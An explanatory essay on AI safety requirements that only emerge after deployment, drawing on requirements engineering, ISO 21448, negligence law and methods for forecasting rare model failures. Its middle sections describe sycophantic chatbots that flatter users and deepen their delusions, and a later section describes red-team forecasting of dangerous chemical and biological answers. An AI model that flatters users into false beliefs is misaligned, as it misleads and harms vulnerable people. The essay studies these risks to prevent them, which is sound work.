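# Which Safety Requirements Can Only Be Known After Deployment Begins

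## Safety requirements, assumptions and deployment

A safety requirement for an AI system is a statement of what must or must not happen in the world because of that system. Examples are that no delivery robot hits a pedestrian and that nobody builds a nerve agent with a chatbot's help. Developers write many requirements before they let anyone use a system, and add others later because a danger, an abuse or a new legal limit came to light only once people were using it. A late requirement is one that somebody first states after deployment has begun. Deployment means the use of a system on real tasks with real consequences, inside or outside the developer's organisation. Two questions about any late requirement are whether someone could have stated it sooner and how a developer can impose it on a system that is already running.

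The vocabulary for both questions comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system has to achieve.

### The Zave–Jackson relation

A program can do everything its designers specified and still cause an accident. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, blamed many such accidents on faulty reasoning about the environment in which the machine works. Requirements concern that environment. For example, a customer for a lift wants the car to come when somebody presses the button, but the computer can only switch a motor and read some sensors. To connect the computer's actions to what the customer wants, designers rely on facts about the lift, such as that the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds when the motor is on and set to "up", and that it travels another 8 inches after the motor stops.

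Jackson distinguished between the requirement (what the customer wants to be true), the domain assumption (what holds whatever the machine does) and the specification (what the machine itself must do). A specification mentions only events and states that the machine shares with its environment, such as the state of a lift's motor switch, so a programmer can implement it without knowing anything about lifts. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary for students, gives much the same definitions. For an AI system, the domain assumptions are mostly beliefs about its users, attackers and surroundings.

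The glossary draws on "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", which Pamela Zave and Jackson also published in 1997. Zave writes that their framework makes it possible to say exactly when requirements engineering has succeeded. With W for the assumptions about the world, S for the specification and R for the requirement, the test is

$$W, S \vdash R$$

The sign ⊢ means "entails". Anyone who accepts W and S can deduce R without knowing anything more about the environment.

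A runway accident shows how the deduction can go wrong. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, describe an airliner that overshot on landing because its avionics prevented the pilot from engaging reverse thrust. The requirement was that reverse thrust be available exactly when the plane is moving on the runway. Software cannot sense that directly, so the specification allowed reverse thrust exactly when pulses arrived from a wheel sensor. The requirement follows from this specification if pulses arrive exactly when the wheels turn, and the wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving on the runway. The second assumption was false on the wet runway, where the plane slid over the water without its wheels turning, so the accident happened even though the software met its specification. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, connects the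 same mistaken assumption with an A320's landing at Warsaw on a rainy day, but only as a possible cause.

The relation has lately come into use for AI agents, programs built on a language model that make payments or bookings for someone. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, designed a gatekeeper that runs an agent's action only if the agent supplies a machine-checkable proof that the action keeps an agreed contract. They proved that the contract's clauses then hold at every instant, even for a malicious agent. The clauses, however, govern the gatekeeper's records. A payment can sit within budget in the records while the service charges an extra fee. Getting from records to world takes two more conditions. The records must go on describing the world correctly, which Ciliberto and colleagues call fidelity, and the clauses must be enough for safety, which they call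 adequacy:

$$\rho(w,s) \wedge C(s) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Safe}(w)$$

Even a contract specification that no agent can break protects people only as far as its assumptions hold, including the assumption that the recorded state correctly describes the actual state of the world.

### The relation applied to a chat assistant

A developer's requirement for a chat assistant might be that it does not lead any user deeper into a delusion. The specification is that it answers politely and refuses a list of forbidden topics. The domain assumption is that users ask short factual questions.

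On that assumption the argument looks passable, because a delusion needs time and repetition to grow, and a question about train times involves neither. The argument is loose, but Godfrey and colleagues also call their own traffic-light example "hand-wavy". They add that it can never be pure mathematics, because W and R describe a physical world that every model only approximates.

The assumption that users ask short factual questions turned out to be wrong for some users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations submitted by people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them. Many believed that the chatbot was conscious, and strong friendships or romantic bonds with it were common. The sample is not representative, but it is enough to show that the assumption does not always hold. Conversations in which the chatbot used certain conversational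 tactics ran twice as long as those without them, though it is unclear which caused which, since a longer conversation also gives a tactic more chances to appear. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of a psychosis or mania emergency, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

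In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a formal model to test one possible repair, a stricter specification under which the assistant may state only true things. In the model, a user is unsure whether to believe a true hypothesis or a false one, for example that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. In each round she voices one of the two, with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot looks at two facts and reports one, and she updates her belief by Bayes' rule. Each fact favours the truth with probability 3/5 and the falsehood with probability 2/5. An impartial chatbot picks between the facts at random, while a sycophantic one picks the fact that best supports the view she has just voiced.

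Suppose the user has voiced the false view. The impartial chatbot reports a fact in its favour 40% of the time. The truthful sycophant can do so whenever at least one of the two facts favours it, which happens with probability 1 − (3/5)² = 64%. If the user thinks the chatbot is impartial, each fact for the false view multiplies her odds on it by 1.5, so twelve more facts for it than against it take her from even odds to over 99% confidence. She also voices the view more often as her belief in it grows. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Confining the chatbot to true facts made these spirals rarer, as did warning the user that it might be sycophantic, but neither measure eliminated them.

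The simulated users are ideal reasoners, and the model gives no rate for real people. But one counterexample is enough to show that a ban on false statements does not guarantee the requirement, even if every user reasons perfectly.

### Four gaps that can appear after release

The most familiar gap is a domain assumption that was false all along or has since become false. The assumption about the wheels on the wet runway was false all along. An assumption that becomes false later is harder to guard against, because the system itself may make it false. Jackson warned that W has to describe the environment as it will be with the machine running in it, and that changes in human habits are hard to predict. Chandra and colleagues describe an accountant who began using a chatbot for everyday office tasks in early 2025 and within weeks believed that he was living in a false universe. His early use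 fitted the assumption about short practical questions, but his later use did not, partly because of his conversations with the chatbot.

Some assumptions about people concern ordinary users, and others concern misuse by people who intend harm. When an assumption about ordinary users fails, the result is a hazard, a condition that can lead to harm when people use the system as intended or in ordinary ways. Carnegie Mellon University's *Safety*, a textbook chapter on machine-learning systems, adds that a hazard is necessary for an accident but not sufficient. For example, a robot moving too fast for its pedestrian detector may still hit nobody. With misuse, it is hard to decide which possibilities to consider. Van Lamsweerde asks whether the designers of an automatic handbrake should worry about a car robber releasing it.

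The requirement may also have been incomplete. OpenAI had long tested how its models handled suicide and self-harm. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for future releases, though people had been becoming attached to chatbots before then.

The requirement may also have changed. For example, a legislature might forbid assistants to act as companions for children. The system would then fall short, even though every assumption still held and the model behaved exactly as specified. From outside, a changed requirement can be hard to tell from an incomplete one. OpenAI added to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, that a model should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to distress. It presented the addition as making longstanding goals more explicit. By that account, the requirement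 had existed for years, but nobody had stated it properly. Readers can't confirm this by comparing the two versions of the text, because a new requirement would also appear as a new sentence.

In the remaining case, the argument is sound but the system does not meet its specification. OpenAI's figures on self-harm come close to this. OpenAI already included self-harm in its standard tests, yet the August 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as desired in only 77% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about it, against 91% for the October version. OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the failure rate in ordinary use is far lower. The scores for psychosis, mania and similar conditions were 27% and 92%, but that comparison is harder to interpret. OpenAI built its new mental-health tests around cases that existing models handled poorly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5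 System Card*. The August model also predates the new wording on delusions, so part of its low score reflects an incomplete requirement.

What a developer should change depends on which gap has opened. Godfrey and colleagues list three ways to repair a broken argument: strengthen the specification, strengthen the assumptions or weaken the requirement. For the chat assistant, the developer could tell the model how to respond to signs of delusion, offer it only to a travel agency's customers so that short factual questions really are the norm, or accept that some harm will occur. If the model fails its specification, the developer has to change the model but can leave the specification as it is. That fix adds no new requirement. A false assumption, however, often leads to a late requirement, because nobody had a reason to write "lead no user deeper into a delusion" while everyone expected questions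 about train times.

### Where a deployed system gets its safety behaviour

A language model's behaviour comes mainly from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer trains the model on a large body of text and then post-trains it, rewarding the responses that human raters or automated graders prefer. The result is a learned policy, a rule for choosing what to do that nobody wrote down. This process can create hazards such as sycophancy, which Chandra and colleagues trace to users' tendency to rate agreeable answers highly.

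Developers surround a model's weights with parts that people can read or replace. A constitution, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, is the developer's written account of how the model should behave. Developers use it in training, in evaluation or in the prompt. The prompt is text that the model receives with each conversation, and a developer can change it without retraining anything. Filters are separate programs that check inputs and outputs and can block them. In 2025, OpenAI post-trained the model, revised the Model Spec and sent sensitive conversations to safer models. It reports an estimated 65% fall in undesired responses on self-harm as the new model and the other safeguards came in. This figure combines their effects, so it can't be used to tell how much each contributed.

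Ciliberto and colleagues argue that text cannot make an agent comply and that training can only make compliance more likely, so neither guarantees it. This weakens the relation on the side of the specification, S, as well as the assumptions about the world, W. For a lift, S is a precise rule and the doubt is about W, but Godfrey and colleagues note that with learned systems S is informal too.

A reinforcement-learning controller, such as one that steers a robot, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Its developer can discourage dangerous actions by subtracting from the reward, or can add a constraint, so that training looks for the learned policy that solves

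$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

where r is the reward at each step, c a cost for unsafe behaviour and d the most cost the developer will accept. Both sums are expectations, so a learned policy can satisfy the constraint and still, once in a long while, do something terrible. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same complaint about reward functions, which lower the probability of unsafe behaviour without ruling it out. He judged that no workable and scalable way of building constraints into training yet existed. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, put a runtime monitor over the learned controller instead, with a simpler, verified controller ready to take over.

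Mathematical guarantees exist for such controllers, but they rest on assumptions. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 321 guarantees from 104 papers and found 423 assumptions behind them. One is that the data a system encounters in use follow the same distribution as the data used to build it. The papers often underspecified their assumptions about sensing and perception, and rarely stated those about neural networks. A developer who does not know what a guarantee assumes will have trouble noticing when the guarantee no longer holds.

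### The stages of deployment

Deployment usually happens in stages, often starting with internal use, when a developer's own staff use a model for real work such as writing the company's code. Because this work has real consequences, a requirement that first emerges here already counts as late. A limited trial follows, with invited testers or a small share of customers. General release then lets anyone use the system through an app or a programming interface, while the developer still runs the model and can change it. Some developers also release the weights, so that anyone can download the model and run it themselves. The stages are different for physical systems. Carnegie Mellon University describes autonomous vehicles moving from simulation to closed tracks and then to public roads with a human driver ready to take over. Deployment of these vehicles begins on the public roads.

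Each stage changes W. Staff know what the system is and can report problems to colleagues, while the public includes children, people in crisis and people looking for a weapon. Rare cases also become more likely to appear as the number of users grows. If 0.07% of users show signs of a psychosis or mania emergency in a given week, a trial with 1,000 similar users has about an even chance of including none that week, while a service with 100 million users would have around 70,000. Once the weights are released, the assumptions must also cover people who modify the system. Anyone with a copy of the weights can retrain them and run them without the prompt and filters on the developer's servers.

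## What it means that a requirement can only be known after deployment

A requirement can be called late whether or not anybody could have stated it before deployment began. Sometimes nobody could have, sometimes finding it would have taken more resources than any developer had, and sometimes the developer did not look.

### Three grades of lateness

A requirement is *strictly late* if the facts that create it did not exist before release and nobody could have predicted them. For example, users may adapt to the system in a way that makes it dangerous, attackers may invent a technique to get around its particular defences, or a legislature may pass a law. Strictly late requirements are the only ones that fully fit the description "can only be known after deployment".

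A requirement is *practically late* if the facts behind it existed before deployment but no feasible test would have revealed them. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a hundred million conversations. The flaw exists at release, but the developer would have to run about a hundred million realistic conversations to have a good chance of seeing it.

A requirement is *avoidably late* if the developer could have found the facts with reasonable effort but did not look, or received a warning and did not act on it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) mentions a driving-automation system that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph until a safety recall. Its makers had programmed it to do this, which broke existing traffic law, so they could have found the problem before deployment by reading the specification.

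The grade determines what a developer can do about a late requirement. Better tests can catch a practically late requirement, and a more careful process can catch an avoidably late one. If the requirement is strictly late, the developer can only prepare to correct the system quickly.

### The argument that strictly late requirements exist

The argument has three premises:

1. A requirement is knowable in advance only if the facts behind it already exist or somebody can predict them.
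2. Deployment brings some of these facts into existence.
3. Nobody can predict all of those new facts in enough detail.

Some requirements therefore cannot be known before deployment. The argument also applies to a law passed for reasons unrelated to deployment, because the law is still a new fact.

The first premise concerns what developers can know before deployment, not what they can write down. A developer who forbids a chatbot to discuss some topic on a hunch might prevent a disaster, but only by luck. A developer can also write a requirement that covers facts not yet known. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a care robot that a caregiver sends to Rooms 12, 15 and 18. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so the robot's checks block that part of the plan. Nobody knew about the procedure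 when they designed the robot, but the rule against entering restricted rooms was already in place. So a new fact does not always create a new requirement.

The second premise is hard to deny because, as Jackson warned, a machine can change the environment it works in. Lehman wrote in 1980 that a program that takes over a human activity becomes "a part of the world it models", according to the summary in *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020). Koopman and Widen point out that robotaxis, for example, may draw passengers away from public transport, which is far safer than human-driven cars, so deaths could rise even if every robotaxi drove as well as a person. This shift can't happen until robotaxis are in service, but Koopman and Widen could describe it before it had happened on any large scale, so a requirement based on it need not be strictly late.

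The premise about prediction is therefore the weak one. Bensalem and colleagues state that the possible failures of agents built on language models are open-ended and that nobody can enumerate them at design time. This is plausible, but someone might still have been able to list a particular failure in advance. For example, anyone can name a pan of hot oil as a fire risk without being able to list every way a kitchen fire might start.

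Whether a requirement can be known before deployment also depends on how detailed the prediction has to be. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) note in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that a road scene has practically infinite variations at the pixel level, so a detailed specification is impossible. An engineer can still write "stop at every sign that requires stopping" without knowing what each picture of a sign will look like. Similarly, *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that if a model's architecture and input can produce invented legal citations in a calculable way, this is a foreseeable engineering risk. A lawyer can know that citations need checking without predicting which case the model will invent.

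The requirements most likely to be strictly late are those that depend on a choice someone makes after seeing the system. An engineer can safely predict that someone will attack a new filter, but that is little help if the engineer needs to know the method. Similarly, predicting that legislators will pass a law is little help to an engineer who needs the exact limits they have yet to negotiate. Strictly late requirements therefore probably exist, but this argument gives no reason to think they are common.

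### Staged release and abstract requirements

One objection is that developers can learn these requirements earlier by trying a system out in stages. Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026), in *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, found requirements emerging this way during 15 months of work on a classifier that sorts citizens' proposals on Brazil's national participation platform by theme. They reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria, only 40% of which the project had formally recorded. The key ones came largely from experiments, model outputs and the work of connecting the classifier to other systems. For example, the team began by grouping proposals automatically, and no requirement specified a vocabulary for the themes. When the team asked for one, someone suggested a government taxonomy, which the team first used for comparison and later adopted as the standard for judging topics.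 This is a single case, studied by a member of the team, and it concerns usefulness more than safety. It does show that a requirement nobody could state at the outset can still be discovered before release.

Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti (2026), in *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce*, describe a continuum from "knowable" requirements, which a team can settle in advance, to "discoverable" ones, which emerge only as the software runs. Their example is an exam-grading program that Weber built with an AI coding assistant. A report for students met its specification and passed its tests, but it offered a checkbox for each marking criterion instead of the readable feedback that was needed. Fixing this took two revisions, and one iteration took minutes. Weber could judge each version immediately because she was the developer, user and subject expert, whereas a developer whose users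 are strangers has to wait for them to react.

The objection therefore defeats many claims that a requirement was strictly late, since a requirement does not qualify if a prototype running on invented data would have revealed the fact behind it. But a requirement discovered in a trial with real consequences is still late, even if the trial put fewer people at risk. A small trial also cannot produce facts that depend on scale. Fifty robotaxis will not change how people travel around a city, and attackers have little reason to study a system that hardly anyone uses.

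A requirement counts as known only when it is specific enough to build or test against. This answers another objection, that developers knew the requirement all along in a general form such as "do no harm". ISO 26262, a standard for faults in road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, which covers almost anything people later learn about a dangerous car. But that definition was little help to an engineer deciding what a robotaxi should do when it cannot handle a situation. Some robotaxis in San Francisco stopped where they were, which lowers the risk of a crash but can block a fire engine. The city's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of interference, and the fire department later reported 74. An engineer can build and test a car against "clear the way for emergency vehicles", but not against "pose no unreasonable risk".

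This reply is open to abuse, because any accident is unprecedented if described in enough detail. Koopman and Widen describe a crash in which another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, struck the pedestrian and stopped. It then lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over, dragging the person underneath. The company tried to portray this as an unforeseeable freak event. The exact sequence may well have been one, but Koopman and Widen's criticism implies a simpler requirement, that a car that has just hit somebody must not move until it has established where that person is. Engineers could have tested that without foreseeing the other vehicle. The fair description is the most general one that an engineer can still build or test against.

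### A test of anticipation

One can grade a late requirement by asking whether a competent team, with the evidence dated before release and a stated budget, would have written it. The requirement was avoidably late if a reasonable budget would have been enough, practically late if only an extravagant one would have been, and strictly late if no budget would have been.

The question is what a competent team could have known before deployment, because the actual team may have kept poor records. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that in product-liability cases, manufacturers' internal risk assessments routinely serve as evidence of which hazards were known or knowable. These documents are valuable because they are dated, but if they were the only evidence that counted, a developer could escape criticism by never assessing anything.

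A competent team would also use what others have published. *RiskLens* (2026) describes several tools that help with this. Farsight, for example, finds reports of past incidents resembling the application a developer is building, and BLIP collects undesirable consequences of technologies from online articles. The team would also talk to people who know the setting. *Requirements Elicitation and Modelling of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023) uses the term "unknown knowns" for knowledge that a stakeholder has but has not passed on to the engineers. For example, a robotaxi company could have asked fire crews how they work at an emergency scene.

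For the budget, negligence law offers a starting point. The American judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is liable for omitting a precaution if its burden B is less than the probability P of the injury multiplied by the loss L. The same reasoning can apply to a search for hazards, except that one search may find several:

$$B < \sum_i p_i L_i$$

Here B is the cost of the search, p is the probability that it reveals a given hazard in time, and L is the harm that revealing the hazard would prevent. A week of interviews with fire crews might be poor value for any single hazard but good value for all of them together. Someone who considers only the hazard that eventually caused harm will get the total wrong. Nobody has precise values for p and L, but if the budget is stated, people who disagree about a grade can see whether they disagree about how much to spend or about the evidence.

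### Hindsight bias

Anyone who applies this test to a real accident already knows what went wrong, so hindsight bias can make the accident seem more predictable than it was. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, measured the effect of this bias on judgements of negligence. They played 76 Stanford students a recording about a city with a new drawbridge. An operator who could raise the bridge in winter would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cost $1,000,000, so by Hand's formula the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10%.

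Some students acted as a planning committee and decided whether to hire the operator. Others acted as jurors after a flood, with instructions to judge the city by what it knew at the time. Both groups heard practically identical testimony. Only 24% of the committee members would have hired the operator, but 57% of the jurors held that the city should have done so. About half of the jurors also heard a warning about hindsight and a request to imagine other outcomes, but 56% of them still found against the city, compared with 58% of the other jurors.

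The testimony made this a close case. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, or about 8%, though never as high as the new bridge. With the evidence this near the 10% line, a small shift in someone's estimate changes the verdict, so the gap would probably be smaller in a clearer case. Kamin and Rachlinski also acknowledge that the committee members may have been the ones who were wrong, because people may underestimate dangers that have not yet occurred.

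Hindsight bias is well established, but it can take different forms. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that found over 800 published articles on it, and adds that safety experts often blame it for weak accident investigations. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated events as less foreseeable after learning the outcome, yet their memories of their own predictions shifted towards what had happened. This shift is a reason to base the test of anticipation on dated documents rather than on what a developer's staff remember expecting.

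The outcome should still carry some weight in judging a decision. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, argues that a bad outcome is evidence of a bad decision, because bad decisions tend to produce worse outcomes. Suppose careless teams miss a certain kind of hazard 30% of the time and careful teams miss it 10% of the time. Learning that a team missed it triples the odds that the team was careless. But if those odds were one to nine beforehand, they are now one to three, so the team was still probably careful.

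An investigator could also use Kamin and Rachlinski's design as a safeguard, by giving the pre-release documents to engineers who do not know what happened and checking whether they list the requirement. It is hard to find such engineers after a famous accident, but most late requirements have other origins.

### Hard cases for the test

If a developer had a perfect simulator of society, it could learn before release how users, attackers and legislators would respond to a system. Deployment would still create new facts, but the developer could predict them, so the premise about prediction would fail. A requirement that is strictly late today would then be practically or avoidably late, depending on the simulator's price. Strict lateness is therefore relative to the prediction methods that exist at release, and a fair grade has to use those methods, not later ones.

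A closed beta makes the phrase "before release" ambiguous. If invited testers work through set exercises, the beta is a test, and a requirement found in it is not late. If they use the system for real work, deployment has begun, however few users there are. Weber's grading program was already deployed when she used it to grade the answers of 27 real students, even though she was its only user. The same requirement can then be classified in two ways, depending on which release is counted. Suppose beta testers adapt to an assistant in a way that nobody could have predicted, and the developer releases it to everyone without acting on their reports. The requirement is strictly late if measured from the start of the beta, but avoidably late if measured from general release, because the developer had the evidence by then.

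A warning from an outsider is harder to judge. In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial suggesting that chatbots could be risky for people prone to delusions. His concern began as a "gut feeling" after he experimented with ChatGPT and similar chatbots, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. PsyPost reports that there were no verified cases at the time, and the editorial's examples were imaginary. In one, a user believes a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot, and in another, a user believes they have devised a plan to save the planet. Reports of real cases followed, and in August 2025 Østergaard published a second editorial on the subject.

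The warning came too late for ChatGPT's first release in 2022, but in time for the models of 2025. It identified the people at risk and a mechanism, which was that a chatbot readily confirms far-fetched ideas. It also included imaginary users, whom a developer could have acted out in long test conversations within days. These tests would not have required proof that chatbots cause delusions, which Østergaard still regarded in 2025 as a hypothesis for research to test.

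The case against the developer looks stronger than it is because, in hindsight, we notice only the warning that came true. If a hundred warnings of similar quality had been published, and each took one employee a week to check, checking them all would take one person about two years. A start-up with three employees could not spare that much time, but a company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users could. So for a large developer's 2025 models, a requirement not to deepen users' delusions seems to have come later than it had to.

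### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) explicitly deals with hazards nobody has identified yet. It covers dangers that arise when no part is faulty, either because the specification is incomplete or because the sensors and algorithms are not good enough. It sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that ran into the back half of an articulated bus because it was tracking only the front half. If its developer had never considered following such a bus, the scenario was unknown and hazardous. After the crash it was known and hazardous, and a successful fix would make it known and safe.

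The developer's aim is to shrink the unknown hazardous area. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), developers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and show through statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. An area's size represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, so one unknown scenario that occurs daily can matter more than a thousand that almost never occur. The 2022 edition also added a clause on the period after release. Abrecht and colleagues explain that, under this clause, developers monitor cars in use to check their earlier risk estimates and find new risks as the surroundings change.

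The sorting has gaps even within its own field. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) found that ISO 21448 suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for measuring how many hazardous scenarios there are. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) found that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behavior", although the sorting depends on it. For example, a robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine may count as safe if "hazardous" means likely to crash. Koopman and Widen criticise the assumption in ISO 21448 that developers can write a complete enough specification before deployment.

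The label "unknown" is too coarse for grading late requirements. It covers a scenario that fire crews could have described to the developer, one too rare for any affordable test to reach, and one that cannot occur until people change their habits. The standard also leaves out cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use. ISO covers attacks on vehicle security in a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434. But attackers who respond to a system's defences are among the most likely sources of strictly late requirements.

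The method is also harder to apply to a general-purpose model. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that traditional safety engineering judges a system in its context of use, so the same humanoid robot needs different safeguards in a care home and in a factory. Evaluations of frontier AI models look mainly at what the model can do, and less at where people will use it. The developer of a self-driving car can start listing scenarios from the roads, speeds and weather it is designed for, but the developer of a chat assistant has no comparable boundary. People use the same text box to ask about train times, draft legal filings and seek help in a crisis.

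## How far testing before release can forecast failures in use

A developer who cannot list every situation in which people will use a chat assistant can still test it on a sample of them. If the test finds no failures, how much that proves depends first on the size of the sample, which is usually tiny compared with the traffic after release.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model gets through n independent test conversations without a failure. If its true failure rate is p per conversation, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible, the 95% upper bound:

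$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug safety specialists also use it, because some side effects are discovered only after a drug goes on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators want them to estimate how often such a side effect occurs from the number of patients in the trials where it did not appear, rather than from the number of later reports.

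If a million test conversations produce no failures, the failure rate is below 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. A service handling a billion conversations could still produce up to 3,000 failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance (1 − e^(−0.1)) of appearing in a million test conversations, but would occur about 100 times in a billion conversations in use. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that people will regularly encounter behaviour that developers had almost no chance of observing.

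The developer would need 30 million test conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing that failure even once. Many requirements are practically late because revealing them before release would take more test conversations than is feasible. A larger testing budget reduces their number, but slowly, since a failure ten times rarer takes ten times as many conversations to find.

The bound also assumes that the test conversations resemble those in use and that someone notices every failure. When a drug trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for it, how many patients they followed and for how long. In chatbot tests, another model often checks for failures. If it catches only one failure in three, the upper bound rises from 3/n to 9/n. If it can't recognise the failure at all, more test conversations won't reveal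 it.

### Forecasting from near misses

An ordinary test records only whether the model failed, not how likely it was to fail. Suppose a model always refuses one dangerous query but answers another in 5 out of 100 attempts. A test that sends each query once will probably record two passes, even though some users would soon get an answer if thousands of them sent queries like the second.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to use this lost information. The work came mainly from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It starts from the elicitation probability of a query, which is the probability that the model's response to it shows some specified behaviour. This is usually between 0 and 1 because a language model picks its words partly at random. The forecast then takes four steps:

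1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, either by sampling many responses or by reading off the probability that the model gives to one particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p, and it spreads out the very small probabilities so that they are easier to compare.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
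4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as the highest flood in a century. For a wide range of distributions, the largest of many samples tends towards one of only three kinds of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the kind named after Gumbel. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

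$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

where a is negative. In a deployment of n queries, the worst one should score about Q, the level that only one query in n exceeds. Putting S(Q) = 1/n into the equation gives

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = aQ + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

The paper gives this formula with log n − b instead of log n + b, but the minus sign does not follow from the line before it.

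Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the cutoff score is −1.5 for the top 1% and −1.0 for the top 0.1%. These scores correspond to elicitation probabilities of 0.011 and 0.066. Each tenfold step in rarity adds 0.5 to the score, so the top 0.001%, the worst query in 100,000, should score 0. Converting back with p = e^(−e^(−Q)) gives a probability of about 0.37. Hardly any test query elicited the behavior more than 7% of the time, but the developer should expect one in 100,000 queries in use to elicit it more than a third of the time. In this example, a is about −4.6 and b about −11.5, and the formula as printed would give a probability of 0.99.

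Jones and colleagues tried the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A version of Claude they had tuned only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries on each. They then used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. Underestimates are the most serious errors here because they give false reassurance. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

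Some forecasts were far off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by more than three on average. Most of these errors concern tiny probabilities, though, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases, no test query worked more than half the time but a later query did, and the forecast had predicted this in 75% of those cases.

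Danger can come from many low-risk queries together as well as from the worst single query. If 100,000 people each send a query with a one-in-100,000 chance of eliciting dangerous instructions, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. The same fitted line can be used to forecast this combined risk.

The method therefore leaves fewer requirements that in practice can only be known after deployment, because 1,000 queries can partly substitute for 100,000. It works only for behaviour that somebody has already named, because testers need to know what to score. Jones and colleagues also assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries, and their simulated attackers never adapted to the model's answers. Their largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion would take six. They expect longer extrapolations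 to work, but in a related experiment their forecasts overshot by more as the extrapolation grew.

Researchers have since improved individual steps. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives more precise estimates of single rare events, which could be used as inputs to the forecast. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates each query's risk more efficiently, then uses extreme value theory to predict the highest risk among unseen queries. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecasting to agents and trains them so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. The last two papers each split one collection of queries or tasks at random into "test" and "deployment" parts, which makes the two parts similar, but real deployments may not resemble the tests that preceded them.

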